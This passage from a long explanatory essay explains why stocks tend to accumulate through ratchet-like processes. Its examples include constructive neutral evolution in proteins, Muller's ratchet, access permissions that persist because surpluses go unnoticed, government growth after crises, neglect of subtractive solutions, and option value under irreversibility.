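The second law also does not limit how much an agent can accumulate in practice. It forbids steady gains from heat at a single temperature, but agents have other sources of energy. Białas (2026), in *Anomalous transport in periodic systems driven by active fluctuations*, points out that swimming bacteria and other systems that consume energy do not obey the balance between forward and reverse movements that holds at equilibrium. Motor proteins in living cells use chemical fuel to haul cargo along fibres. On a larger scale, it is easy to get directed motion from undirected motion, and Reimann's everyday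 examples are the windmill and the self-winding watch. A quartermaster with food, wages and lorries is much further from equilibrium than any of these, and can maintain a lopsided rule for as long as the supplies last.

Physics gives no general reason to expect accumulation either. A hot pawl drives the wheel backwards, and a camp's procedures may similarly preserve losses more often than gains. Even if they preserve more gains, the store may stop growing because removals increase with the surplus. The wheel differs in this respect, since later turns are no harder to keep than earlier ones.

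## Dependence: how chance gains become hard to undo in evolution

A surplus in a camp may become harder to undo the longer it lasts, unlike a turn of a ratchet wheel. Suppose the quartermaster orders 50 blankets too many and, before anyone sends them back, the camp takes in 50 more people. Returning the blankets would now leave people cold. The new arrivals have come to depend on the surplus, though nobody decided to keep it and no rule favoured it. This process is called *entrenchment*, and biologists have studied it closely in molecules that acquired partners by accident and can no longer work without them.

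Biologists use *genetic drift* to mean random change in how common a genetic variant is. This change has no preferred direction, so it corresponds to the widening spread of a fair walk, not to drift in the sense of a steadily changing average.

### A remedy that comes before the fault

In 1999 the biologist Arlin Stoltzfus gave the name *constructive neutral evolution* to a process that adds working parts to a living system without improving it. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit (2025), in *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour*, explain it with two proteins, A and B, that stick together by chance and serve no function by doing so. Recent estimates suggest that such contacts may make up to a fifth of all interactions between human proteins.

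A mutation then changes the shape of A so that it could not work alone. The mutation does no harm, because B is already attached and happens to hold A in a working shape. Without B, carriers of the mutation would leave fewer offspring, and natural selection would normally remove it. With B attached, the mutation may die out, or it may spread through the whole population by luck. If it spreads, the cell does exactly what it did before, but A can no longer work without B, so selection starts to remove any mutation that separates them.

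The fungus *Neurospora* may provide a real case. Its genes contain introns, stretches that the cell must cut out of the RNA copy of a gene before it can use the copy. Some introns in its mitochondria, the cell's power-producing compartments, cut themselves out, as their ancestors did. Others need help from a protein called CYT-18. The conventional account, in which these introns broke first and CYT-18 later evolved to help them, has a problem, because a broken intron is harmful and selection should have eliminated it before CYT-18 could help.

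Stoltzfus proposed the opposite order. In some species CYT-18 binds to introns without helping to cut them out, which suggests that the binding is older than the need for it. If so, the first introns to break did no damage, and others could then break harmlessly too. CYT-18 would then have both caused the introns to decay and compensated for their decay.

The parasite *Trypanosoma brucei* has a far more elaborate system, which uses over 1,000 small guide RNAs and 70 proteins to add or delete more than 3,000 letters in its RNA. This editing only restores messages that its ancestors' genes produced directly. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, caution that the neutral explanation of this system relies more on logical argument than on evidence.

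### Why repetition is likelier than reversal

A mutation can free A from B only by undoing the particular fault that B masks, but it can deepen the dependence by causing any other fault that B can mask, and there are usually many of these.

A simplified calculation shows how much more likely faults can be to accumulate than to be reversed. Proteins are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acid. Suppose that B can mask faults at 100 positions in A, and that A can work alone only if every position has its original amino acid. After the first fault, a mutation at any of the other 99 positions adds a second. Only a mutation at the faulty position can remove the first, and only one of the 19 possible replacements there restores the original amino acid. If all replacements are equally likely, the next change in the number of faults is 99 × 19 = 1,881 times as likely to be an increase as a decrease.

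The imbalance shrinks as faults accumulate, because fewer sound positions remain and more faulty ones could revert. The two rates become equal at 95 faults, so the number of faults levels off there. But the dependence is much more durable than any one fault, since A becomes independent only if all 100 positions have their original amino acids at once. Real proteins tolerate many replacements, so their odds are less extreme. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues say the theory is still largely verbal and needs a proper mathematical treatment.

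Catherall-Ostler and Dixit give two further reasons to expect the process to repeat. A new dependence may mask further faults, as an RNA-editing system does, and living systems generally tolerate an added component better than a missing one. Repetition is still not inevitable. Marsupials edit a single letter in one of their mitochondrial RNAs, and the process seems to have stopped there.

Most harmless mutations die out, even when B masks them. A new mutation starts in one of a population's N copies of a gene and, as in the gambler's ruin problem, has a 1/N chance of spreading to all of them. But a larger population also produces more mutations. If each copy has a chance u of mutating in each generation, about Nu mutations appear per generation, and a fraction 1/N of them eventually spread to every copy. The population therefore acquires harmless mutations at the rate u, whatever its size.

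Speijer, a critic of constructive neutral evolution, has questioned whether the theory adds anything to the familiar fact that neutral mutations can spread by chance. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit reply that constructive neutral evolution results from mutation, selection against harmful changes and genetic drift acting together, when a system can mask faults before they occur and when additions arise, or survive, more readily than removals. They do not consider it a new force alongside mutation, migration, selection and genetic drift. Genetic drift alone may make one lineage more complex by luck, but it cannot raise complexity systematically.

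This answer seems right, since a fair walk and a walk with odds of 1,881 to 1 have very different results even though every step of both is random. But it depends on the bias, which researchers have to establish separately for each system. If simplifying changes arise more often or do less harm, the bias reverses and the same process removes parts. Stoltzfus calls this *reductive neutral evolution*. Defenders of the theory therefore do not claim that life in general tends to become more complex.

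### Experiments on proteins

Accidental duplication of a gene gives a cell a spare copy, and each copy can then mask faults in the other. Després, Dubé and colleagues (2024), in *Compensatory mutations potentiate constructive neutral evolution by gene duplication*, tested whether this masking could make the copies depend on each other. They used a yeast enzyme, Fcy1, that works as a pair of identical proteins. According to a commentary by Chou, Houghton and colleagues (2024), *Constructive neutral evolution of homodimer to heterodimer transition*, the experimenters made nearly every version of Fcy1 that differs from the original by one amino acid and kept the versions that did not work. They then mated yeast cells so that each offspring had two different broken versions, and looked for offspring in which the enzyme worked again.

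At least 207 combinations worked. In one of them, the first protein has a fault in its active site, the part that carries out the reaction. The second has a working active site but disables its partner's. Two proteins of the first kind have no working site, and two of the second kind disable each other. A mixed pair works because the second protein's site remains active. None of the 207 combinations made the yeast fitter than the original enzyme did, but a cell with such a combination can no longer lose either gene, because the remaining protein would form only inactive pairs.

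The experiment shows that gene copies can easily become dependent on each other in this way, but not how often they do so in nature. The gene for Fcy1 has duplicated several times in nature, but its copies have not become dependent in this way in any known yeast lineage. Duplicates usually disappear before they become dependent. According to *Moderate prevalence and evolutionary causes of paralogous compensation in humans*, most lose their function or vanish within a few million years. *A direct experimental test of Ohno’s hypothesis* also found that mutations, most of them harmful, quickly inactivated one of two copies. The usual fate of a spare gene is therefore closer to reductive than to constructive evolution.

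Even a rare outcome can become common if it lasts. If a cell lineage duplicates 1,000 genes over time, and each duplicate is 50 times as likely to disappear as to become locked to its partner, about 20 pairs will become locked. If the other duplicates vanish within a few million years and the locked pairs never do, eventually only the locked pairs will remain. Some natural pairs do behave like this. In *Duplicated Genes May Reduce Resilience in Yeast*, Kwon reports on a study of duplicated yeast genes in which the loss of one copy made the other fail.

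Pairs of identical proteins can also become entrenched. UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity* (2020) describes a study by Georg Hochberg, Joseph Thornton and colleagues of steroid hormone receptors, proteins that respond to hormones such as oestrogen. They inferred the sequences of ancient receptors from modern ones, made the ancient proteins in the laboratory and tested how pairing affected their function. The receptors had kept their paired form for 450 million years, but the ancient proteins worked just as well without it.

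The explanation involves hydrophobic amino acids, which mix with oil but not with water. On the surface of a single protein, they make the protein unstable or cause it to clump, so selection removes mutations that put them there. But where two proteins touch, the contact keeps water away, so these mutations do no harm. Hydrophobic amino acids then build up until the two proteins can no longer separate safely. The team calls this process a *hydrophobic ratchet*. It examined hundreds of protein pairs and found that most of the contact surfaces had become too hydrophobic for the proteins to exist on their own.

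The share of pairs that are useless is harder to estimate. Abrusán and Foguet (2023), in *An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes*, analysed 992 pairs of identical proteins that each bind a smaller molecule. When both partners help to form the binding site, pairing usually matters to the protein's function. When the site lies entirely within one partner and the contact surface between the two is small or medium-sized, pairing probably contributes nothing in about 35 per cent of cases, and perhaps in as many as 42 per cent.

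They also found that mutation alone does not determine which amino acids make up the contact surfaces, so the hydrophobic ratchet has limits. The amino acid cysteine was about four times as common among new mutations there as in the surfaces themselves, which suggests that selection removes most of it.

Abrusán and Foguet add that selection preserves most of these surfaces, including many that may have no function. An entrenched part would last as long as a useful one, though biologists often treat long preservation as a sign of usefulness. Selection keeps an entrenched part because removing it now does harm, whether or not adding it ever did any good.

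Reconstructing ancestral proteins can separate the two possibilities. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues describe such a test of a proton pump, which moves acid across membranes inside cells. The pump contains a ring of ten proteins. Most organisms with complex cells build this ring from two related kinds of protein, but fungi need three. Researchers put a reconstructed ancestral version into modern yeast and found that the third kind had added no new function. A similar study of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, found that the first step, from single proteins to pairs, may have been neutral, but the next, from pairs to groups of four, immediately improved how it worked. Most other proposed cases of constructive neutral evolution remain speculative.

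Entrenchment does not always prevent simplification. The spliceosome, the machine that removes introns in complex cells, consists of five RNAs and over a hundred proteins. In *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis*, Vosseberg and Snel (2017) trace its core to introns that once removed themselves, and attribute most of its growth to neutral evolution. But it grew in bursts, and it lost parts again in lineages whose genomes became compact.

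### A ratchet that harms its bearer

An entrenched protein pair may be useless but harmless, whereas *Muller's ratchet*, which the geneticist Hermann Joseph Muller described in 1964, accumulates harmful mutations. It operates in organisms that reproduce without sex, where an offspring inherits all its parent's mutations and may add some of its own. Sometimes the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations all happen to die or to have only offspring with additional mutations. The population has then lost its best genome and can recover it only if a rare mutation reverses exactly the right fault. The next-best genome becomes the best, until it is lost in the same way.

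John Haigh worked out in 1978 how large the best group is. If a population has N members, each acquires U new harmful mutations on average, and each mutation lowers its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction s, the number of individuals in the best group is about

N × exp(−U/s).

In a population of 10,000, with one new harmful mutation for every ten births and each mutation reducing fitness by 2 per cent, the group with the fewest harmful mutations has about 67 individuals. In a population of 1,000 it has about 7, and chance can easily wipe them out. If each mutation reduced fitness by 10 per cent instead, the group would number about 3,700 in the population of 10,000, because selection would remove most carriers quickly. Mild mutations can therefore be more dangerous in the long run than serious ones, because selection leaves more of them in place.

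As harmful mutations build up, the population may shrink, which makes further losses of the group with the fewest mutations more likely and can end in extinction. Experiments with viruses, bacteria and yeast have confirmed that harmful mutations accumulate in this way.

Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, stops the ratchet because it can rebuild the genome that the population lost. Suppose each parent has a fault in a different gene, and each offspring receives a single copy of each gene, from either parent at random. A quarter of the offspring will have neither fault and a quarter will have both. Those with neither restore the best genome, while selection removes many of those with both, along with their faults. In some plants, even occasional sex seems to be enough to stop the ratchet. The Amazon molly, a fish that reproduces almost entirely without sex, has lasted some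 500,000 generations, perhaps because it began as a hybrid with unusually varied genes and has since acquired some genes from related species.

A camp could lose its best procedures in the same way if each new quartermaster copied the previous one's whole rulebook, mistakes included. Comparing two old rulebooks would often reveal the errors, since they are unlikely to share the same ones.

### A wall or a push

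In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that life could get from simple organisms to whales and oak trees without any tendency towards greater complexity. Life started close to a wall of minimum complexity, below which nothing can live. Lineages near the wall could only become more complex, so average and maximum complexity rose even if increases and decreases were equally likely everywhere else. Gould compared this to a drunk who staggers at random along a pavement between a wall and a gutter, and always ends up in the gutter. Bacteria remain extremely abundant, as one would expect if nothing pushes lineages away from the wall.

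The wall is a reflecting floor, like the one that raises the average stock of camps that start with empty stores. The palaeontologist Daniel McShea calls a trend *passive* if it results from such a boundary, and *driven* if increases outnumber decreases throughout the range, including far from the wall. In a 1994 paper he set out three ways to distinguish the two kinds of trend.

| Test | What it compares | Sign of a driven trend | Sign of a passive trend |
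|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | The simplest members of a group at different times | The minimum rises | The minimum stays where it was |
| Ancestor and descendant | Pairs of related species far from the wall | Increases clearly outnumber decreases | Increases do not outnumber decreases |
| Subclade | Branches of the family tree far from the wall, when the whole group has a long tail towards high values | The branches have the same kind of tail | The branches do not have it |

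Stores that start empty and make fair mistakes would count as passive on all three. Their average stock rises, but some stores are still empty after 10,000 mistakes. The next mistake at a store with 200 blankets is as likely to be a loss as a gain. If many stores held 200 blankets each and each made another 100 mistakes, their stocks would spread evenly on both sides of 200.

McShea had already applied the second test to the backbones of mammals, measuring complexity by the differences between the vertebrae in one spine. He found no general tendency for descendants to have more complex spines than their ancestors. But when John Alroy compared the body sizes of fossil mammals from North America in 1998, he found that new species were on average about 9 per cent heavier than older species of the same genus. The result depends on the trait, so evidence about size or spines does not settle what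 happened to the number of parts in a protein complex.

A trend can also be "driven" without natural selection rewarding the increase. Constructive neutral evolution would produce such a trend, because its additions outnumber its removals even far from any minimum. McShea's tests can show that something pushes complexity upwards, but distinguishing an advantage from a ratchet requires experiments like those on proteins.

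### Cell groups and animal behaviour

Groups of cells may become entrenched too. Yeast can change from single cells to clusters through one mutation that disables a gene. In *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016) modelled what could prevent such a change from being easily reversed. Their cells alternate between conditions that favour groups and conditions that favour single cells, where single cells start with a 10 per cent advantage. While the cells live in groups, they acquire mutations that improve group life by about 3 per cent on average. Each mutation also helps grouped cells slightly in the conditions that favour single cells, but harms any cell that returns to living alone.

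With these figures, three average mutations are enough to cancel the single cells' advantage even in the conditions that suit them. Selection favours these mutations for their immediate benefit, and the obstacle to going back is a side effect. A second kind of mutation makes the change back less likely to occur, and each kind promotes the other. But the outcome depends on the size of the single cells' advantage. When Libby and colleagues raised it to 50 per cent, the ratchet made no visible difference within the time they simulated.

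Catherall-Ostler and Dixit propose that constructive neutral evolution also shapes animal behaviour. Their main example is the egg-laying ritual of stingless bees, in which workers of various species tap the queen, dart at her, push her or freeze before her. Perhaps workers originally only tapped the queen with their antennae, which made her strongly inclined to come and lay. A mutation that made workers also dart at her might otherwise have provoked a fight, but a queen already set on laying would ignore the darting. Darting could then spread by chance, as could further odd behaviours, as long as they did little harm.

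Experiments on burying beetles provide some support. The parents feed their young partly digested carrion, and the larvae of one species generally die without their parents' oral fluids, even when they have liquefied food. If parental care masks faults in the larvae, removing it should expose those faults to selection. When researchers removed it, the beetles quickly lost much of their genetic variation, as expected. This result fits dependence on care, but it does not show that the care became more complex through neutral steps.

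The comparative evidence is weaker. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit cite 13 comparisons of signals, such as call length or the number of head bobs, in frogs, birds, lizards and ants. A model with no selective cause ranked first in seven comparisons and second in four. This suggests that many signals vary by chance, but such a model could also fit signals that became simpler as often as they became more complex. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit also expect complexity to vary with the strength of genetic drift, which is greater in small populations. But strictly harmless mutations take over at the same rate in populations of any size, so this prediction holds only if the additions are slightly harmful.

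They acknowledge another possible objection, that whole behaviours take energy and so are less often harmless than a chance contact between molecules. They describe the evidence for their proposal as limited and say the best support would come from watching the process happen or finding an unambiguous trace of it in the genome.

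## Selective correction: why losses are noticed and excess is not

Entrenchment protects a gain because removing it would do harm. But in an organisation, a gain may also last because nobody notices it, even if removing it would be harmless. As with the software agent's permissions, only a shortage stops work. A nurse who loses access to her ward's records will ring the IT desk within the hour, but nobody rings to report that she can still open the records of a ward she left two years ago. Similarly, a department that runs short of money in March asks for more, while one that received too much has little reason to mention it.

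In *selective correction*, people reverse errors in one direction more often because they hear about those errors more often. Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications*, drawing on their own experience of managing access at several companies. An administrator has to change the settings when a system refuses a legitimate request, but a mistake that permits too much often stays hidden until a review, a team hired to attack the system or a real break-in reveals it.

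### Unequal detection is enough

Suppose a hospital's IT desk makes 1,000 mistakes in a year. Half of them leave somebody without a permission they should have, and half leave somebody with one they should not. The administrator reverses every mistake of either kind that she learns of. She hears about 90 per cent of the missing permissions because they interfere with somebody's work. She learns of only 5 per cent of the surplus ones, through occasional spot checks. At the end of the year, 50 permissions are still missing and 475 surplus ones remain, so the staff hold 425 more than they should.

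If nobody ever finds the rest, p_G in the drift formula is 0.95 and p_L is 0.1, and both values depend only on the chances of detection. If each year's spot checks also find 5 per cent of the older surplus, the surplus will level off at about 9,500 permissions, taking nearly 14 years to get halfway there.

The remaining mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. The 50 missing permissions are ones that nobody needed during the year, so their loss does little harm. Spot checks catch surplus permissions more or less at random, so the 475 that remain include about the same proportion of dangerous ones as before.

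### What administrators do about a complaint

So far the administrator has restored exactly what was missing, but in practice the repair often grants too much. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, reports that an earlier study of online forums and mailing lists found that administrators had resolved 38.1 per cent of access-denied problems by granting more access than was needed. That study, *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017), attributes many of these mistakes to trial and error. The software gives administrators too little information about why it refused a request, so they try one change after another until the request succeeds. The rate may well be lower for routine complaints, because people mostly turn to forums with problems they couldn't solve themselves.

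Shen and colleagues ran a trial in which 32 professionals each tried to solve six real problems on a file server and a database. Half saw the original error messages, and half saw messages with more detail about who had been denied what access. The first group granted too much access in 27 of its 96 attempts, and the second in only one. In one problem, a database user lacked one uncommon privilege. Half of the first group gave that user every privilege on the table, some after trying other privileges at random. Since the more detailed messages nearly eliminated these mistakes, most of them probably came from not knowing what was missing rather than from indifference to security.

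In a second trial, described in *Multiview*, Shen, Shan and Zhou gave five problems to 11 professionals and 9 computer science students. A security expert judged 44 per cent of the unaided attempts insecure. In the problem with the most mistakes, a student volunteer could not open this year's applications to a university. Seven of the ten people who tried it unaided chose an insecure solution. Four of them made the volunteer an admissions officer, which also opened sensitive files such as financial records. Nobody granted too much access in the simplest problem.

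Shen and colleagues add that administrators may not examine a change thoroughly once the blocked request goes through. By then the user has stopped complaining, and users rarely complain about having too much access.

Both trials took place on practice machines and gave participants only missing permissions to repair, so they did not measure how often administrators who find a surplus remove too much. But the results suggest a correction to the hospital's figures. If 38 per cent of its 450 repairs each add one surplus permission, and spot checks find 5 per cent of those too, the year's surplus rises from 425 to about 590. More than a quarter of that surplus then comes from new mistakes made while correcting old ones, which is a different cause of growth from unequal persistence.

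### How unused permissions build up

Surplus permissions accumulate when people change jobs. An accountant who moves to sales will ask for access to the sales files on her first morning, but nobody in either department needs to have her access to the accounts files removed. After four moves, she may have access for five jobs but use only what she needs for her current one. Security specialists call this *privilege creep*.

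Excess can also survive in widely used software. Xiang and colleagues built a tool that compares which requests a website accepts before and after a settings change. They ran it on the version histories of 193 publicly available web software packages and found 168 new security holes in 72 of them. In one case, an administrator had blocked public access to database files whose names ended in ".sql" but not to a compressed copy ending in ".sql.gz", which contained user data and administrators' account details. A gap like this does not stop a website from working, so ordinary users have no reason to report it.

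Sometimes people know about the excess. EdScoop's *Universities still granting admin privileges to all employees, survey finds* reports on a survey of 59 members of a group for university IT support staff. In 2017, about 30 per cent said their institutions automatically gave every employee administrator rights. The share was the same in 2022, although more institutions had begun to grant these rights only on request. These institutions chose their policy, so the excess did not accumulate through slips, but the survey does indicate how long an excess can last when it causes no trouble for the people who hold it.

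### Governments after a crisis

Economists have found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. British government spending grew from 9 per cent of national product in 1890 to 37 per cent in 1955. Peacock and Wiseman (1961) showed in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* that spending rose sharply during wars and fell afterwards, but settled at a higher level than before.

Peacock and Wiseman explained this by a *displacement effect*. In quiet times, voters have fairly fixed ideas about how much tax is tolerable, which holds spending down even if people would like more public services. A war makes much higher taxes acceptable, and by the time it ends people have grown used to them, so the taxes are easier to keep than they were to introduce. Wars also leave pensions and debts to pay, and they draw attention to neglected problems, such as poor housing and health services.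 To find out whether war costs alone explained the lasting rise, they excluded war-related spending and then peacetime defence. The same pattern of peaks and higher levels remained.

Taxpayers notice taxes, whereas the hospital's surplus is invisible. But after a war, the level that people regard as normal changes. The British figures are evidence only about persistence, not symmetric errors, because wars push spending up and Peacock and Wiseman had no equally large downward shocks to compare them with. Even on persistence, they cautioned that upheavals do not inevitably produce a lasting increase.

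The economic historian Robert Higgs extended the idea from spending to government powers in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). As Econlib summarises it, the United States federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. Much of the power it gained in each crisis lapsed afterwards, but never all of it. Higgs called this a ratchet effect.

Higgs objects in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that many economists tested the claim on spending alone. He considers the institutional and ideological legacy more important, citing the Americans who ran the war effort in the 1940s and then influenced foreign and defence policy for decades through the contacts and beliefs they had acquired. This is plausible, and it resembles entrenchment more than a failure to notice excess. It also makes the theory harder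 to test, because there are no yearly figures for contacts and beliefs.

The figures for taxes and transfers support the ratchet fairly well. *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2024) reports that American tax revenue rose from 9.8 per cent of national income in 1941 to 17.3 per cent in 1943. In 1946 it was still 14.7 per cent, so only about a third of the increase had gone. The paper also describes how Beetsma and colleagues (2016) found that transfers, which are payments to households such as veterans' benefits, fell when defence spending rose at the start of the war and rose when it was cut at the end. Transfers rose more for each point of defence spending cut than they had fallen for each point added.

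Granese and colleagues reanalysed the same data and confirmed this ratchet, but found that it depended on the economy. After a year of good growth, defence cuts led to lasting increases in both transfers and revenue. After a year of weak growth or recession, a rise in defence spending coincided with higher transfers but lower revenue, which they call a "reverse ratchet". Currency crises seem to have lasting effects too. *Crises and government* (2018) found that governments were larger five years after such a crisis and larger still after ten. If the crisis measures had been lapsing slowly, the increase should have shrunk.

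Other evidence goes against the theory. Perlego's *Public Expenditure* cites work by Musgrave (1969) indicating that the displacement effect operated only briefly in Britain and West Germany after the world wars, and less strongly in the United States. A crisis may even lead a government to give up powers. A commentary in People's Pundit Daily (2018), by a writer who usually sides with Higgs, mentions Chile, where sweeping liberalisation followed heavy state control. It also suggests that International Monetary Fund research may support the idea that economic crises force governments to scale back.

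Many crisis measures have ended. Britain abolished its wartime identity cards in 1952 and food rationing in 1954. Hall (2025) describes an extension of Higgs's theory to the creation and expansion of the American nuclear arsenal, but that arsenal has shrunk greatly since the 1960s. Crises therefore seem to leave governments larger often, but not always. Visibility may partly explain why some measures end and others persist, because ration books and identity cards were a daily nuisance to nearly everyone. Econlib's later examples of the ratchet include the surveillance that the United States introduced after the attacks of September 2001, which most people never notice.

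### Rules and the neglect of subtraction

Rules may accumulate for similar reasons. After an accident that a rule might have prevented, people demand one. A needless rule wastes a few minutes for each of many people, so none of them has much reason to campaign for its repeal. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* mentions significant growth in both regulatory documents and government spending. The growth in documents is weak evidence, though, since it may reflect more detailed drafting and does not show how many rules ended. Like the camp's surplus, a growing rulebook will eventually level off if repeals rise in proportion to its size.

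People may also fail to think of removing anything. In one experiment in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021), 197 participants had to alter a Lego structure so that it could support a heavy brick. Its roof rested on a single block at one corner. Participants would earn a dollar for succeeding but lose ten cents for every piece they added. The best solution was to remove that block and let the roof rest on the wider layer below. Only 41 per cent of participants did this. Among those whom the experimenters reminded that removing pieces was free, 61 per cent did.

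The reminder did not change the task or the payment, so some participants must have overlooked removal when they weren't prompted. The Week's *Why people systematically discard subtractive solutions* (2021) explains that additive ideas come to mind quickly, while subtractive ones take more effort. The tendency also appeared outside the laboratory. When a new university president asked for suggestions, only 11 per cent involved removing something.

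The Lego experiment tested which changes people make in the first place, not which mistakes they reverse, so its results don't explain why surpluses last. A preference for adding makes people acquire things more often than they give them up, and the stock would then grow even if every change lasted equally long. To test for a bias in undoing, an experimenter would have to introduce equal numbers of mistaken additions and removals, then count how many of each participants corrected.

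Undoing may come more naturally than the Lego result suggests. *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (2021), a commentary in the journal *Nature*, points out that when people imagine how events could have turned out differently, they more often undo something they did than add something they failed to do. An administrator who remembers granting a permission by mistake may therefore readily think of withdrawing it. Her successor, who finds the same permission among thousands of others, has no mistake to remember and may see it as an ordinary part of the system. If so, people would neglect subtraction more with old surpluses than with new ones. The commentary leaves open, however, how far the readiness to undo events extends to removing existing features.

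### When excess is easier to notice

Some surpluses cost money every month. A spare delivery van needs insurance and a parking space, and somebody has to approve the bills. A missing van may cause less trouble, because drivers can share. Suppose a company makes 1,000 mistakes over many years, half leaving it with one van too many and half with one too few. If its finance office finds 90 per cent of the surplus vans, but drivers report only half of the missing ones, 50 surplus vans and 250 shortages remain, and the fleet is 200 vans too small.

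Military budgets may behave this way. Granese and colleagues cite Cappella Zielinski and colleagues (2017), who compared countries since the Second World War and found that recessions affect military spending more than growth does. In a recession, revenue falls and more people need unemployment benefits, so a large defence budget is an obvious thing to cut. When growth returns, governments have no equally strong reason to restore it. Economic upturns and downturns of equal size could therefore shrink a defence budget over time.

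Audits can raise the chance that somebody finds a surplus, but that chance starts far below the chance that somebody notices a loss. If the hospital doubled its spot checks and found 10 per cent of its surplus permissions instead of 5, the first year's surplus would fall only from 425 to 400, leaving aside the excess from careless repairs. Auditors also have a harder task than the people who complain. A nurse knows at once that she cannot open a record, whereas an auditor has to establish that nobody will need a permission. An auditor who is unsure has good reason to leave the permission in place, because he will hear the next day if he was wrong to withdraw it but will probably hear nothing if he was wrong to keep it.

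After a break-in, however, managers have a strong reason to remove excess permissions and may remove necessary ones too. The number of permissions may therefore rise in many small steps and fall in a few large ones. Like the camp's occasional clean-ups, these purges keep the surplus from growing without limit, but if they come at random about once every eight years, the hospital's surplus will still average 3,400 permissions.

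## Option value and irreversibility

An auditor who leaves a doubtful permission in place may only be avoiding trouble, but it sometimes makes sense to keep something until it is clear whether it will be needed. If it could not be replaced, keeping it may be sensible even when giving it up looks better on average. The reason is *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open while information is still to come. Option value affects careful decisions, not mistakes, so it can raise or lower a stock even if nobody errs.

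Two papers brought the idea into economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth undeveloped. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

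### A wood and a warehouse

Suppose a camp owns a wood and could clear it for farmland. The farmland would earn £40,000 this year and £120,000 in total afterwards. The wood would earn £30,000 this year. After that, it would be worth £180,000 if its springs are clean and £20,000 if they aren't. Both outcomes are equally likely, and a survey will show by next year whether the springs are clean. Nobody can restore the wood once it has been cleared.

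If the camp had to decide today once and for all, it would compare £160,000 from clearing the wood with an average of £130,000 from keeping it, and would clear it. But it can also wait for the survey, then keep the wood if the springs are clean and clear it if they aren't. In thousands of pounds, that is worth

30 + ½ × 180 + ½ × 120 = 180,

which is 20 more than clearing it now.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value as the advantage of choosing after the news arrives instead of before. If W is the later value of the wood and F the later value of the farmland, it equals

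E[max(W, F)] − max(E[W], E[F]).

A camp that sees both values and takes the larger gets £150,000 on average, while one that chooses by the averages gets £120,000. The option value is therefore £30,000, and it can never be negative, because anyone with information can ignore it. Waiting costs the camp £10,000 of this year's income, which leaves the net gain of £20,000. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses that term for the net gain.

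Without a survey, waiting would be worth only £150,000, and the camp should clear the wood at once. It should also clear at once if it could restore the wood next year at no cost, because it would collect the higher farm income this year and still choose after the survey, for a total of £190,000. Uncertainty therefore justifies waiting only when the decision-maker can learn something by waiting and cannot undo the act.

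Option value favours keeping in this example, but it favours holding back when the irreversible act is an acquisition. Suppose the camp can sign a perpetual lease on a warehouse for a single payment of £100,000. The warehouse would save it £20,000 this year. Later savings will total £150,000 if a railway reaches the camp and £30,000 if it doesn't, again with equal chances. Signing now brings an average net gain of £10,000. If the camp waits a year and signs only if the railway comes, its average net gain is £25,000. But if the landlord would refund the full payment next year, signing now would bring an average net gain of £45,000, so the camp should sign without waiting to learn about the railway.

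Option value therefore favours whichever choice keeps the other available. If a thousand camps with such woods went by the averages, all of them would clear the woods immediately. If they considered option value, all would keep the woods for the first year and about 500 would keep them permanently. Camps offered the lease would hold fewer warehouses than if they went by the averages. In both cases the effect ends when the information arrives, so option value changes the level of a stock without making it grow year after year.

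Irreversibility has the opposite effect on careless acts. Careless quartermasters gradually lose woods and collect leases because nobody can reverse their mistakes, while careful ones keep the woods and avoid the leases for the same reason. To predict which way a stock will go, one therefore has to know both which acts are irreversible and whether the people performing them look ahead.

### When doing nothing is irreversible

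Delay can close off a choice, even though people often use option value to argue for it. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider a polluted lake whose trout may die out if nobody builds a treatment plant. The authorities can let the pollution resume if they build the plant and then learn that the lake was in no danger. But if they don't build it and the lake passes a critical point, later treatment may be useless. The nutrients that caused the damage may fall to their old level without the trout returning, because another species has replaced them.

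Here option value favours acquiring something early. Fisher and Hanemann calculate it by comparing how useful later information would be if the plant were built with how useful it would be if it were not. Option value favours whichever choice leaves more scope for using that information. But the money spent on a plant can't be recovered, so either choice may involve something irreversible. The OECD describes the same conflict in climate policy, where acting early commits money to controls and acting late commits the world to more warming.

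Few studies have measured option value. According to the OECD, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest in Costa Rica, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. The effect was much larger in a survey of 158 people about Clear Lake in Iowa. The compensation respondents wanted for giving up a year in which to learn more was over three-quarters of what they would pay for cleaner water. That sample is small, and the two results concern different decisions, so they give little idea of how large option value typically is.

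The effect on behaviour isn't universal either. The original results deal mainly with all-or-nothing choices, and a planner who can clear part of a wood faces a harder problem. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that uncertainty and irreversibility encourage caution more widely than economists had recognised, but identifies an exception when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

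### A firm that can buy but not sell

Abel and Eberly (1995), in *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation*, worked out what irreversibility does to a capital stock over decades, which a choice between this year and next doesn't show. Their firm can buy machines at a fixed price but can never sell them. Demand for its product rises and falls by random percentages, with average growth rate μ and volatility σ. An extra machine brings in more revenue when demand is high and less when the firm already has many machines.

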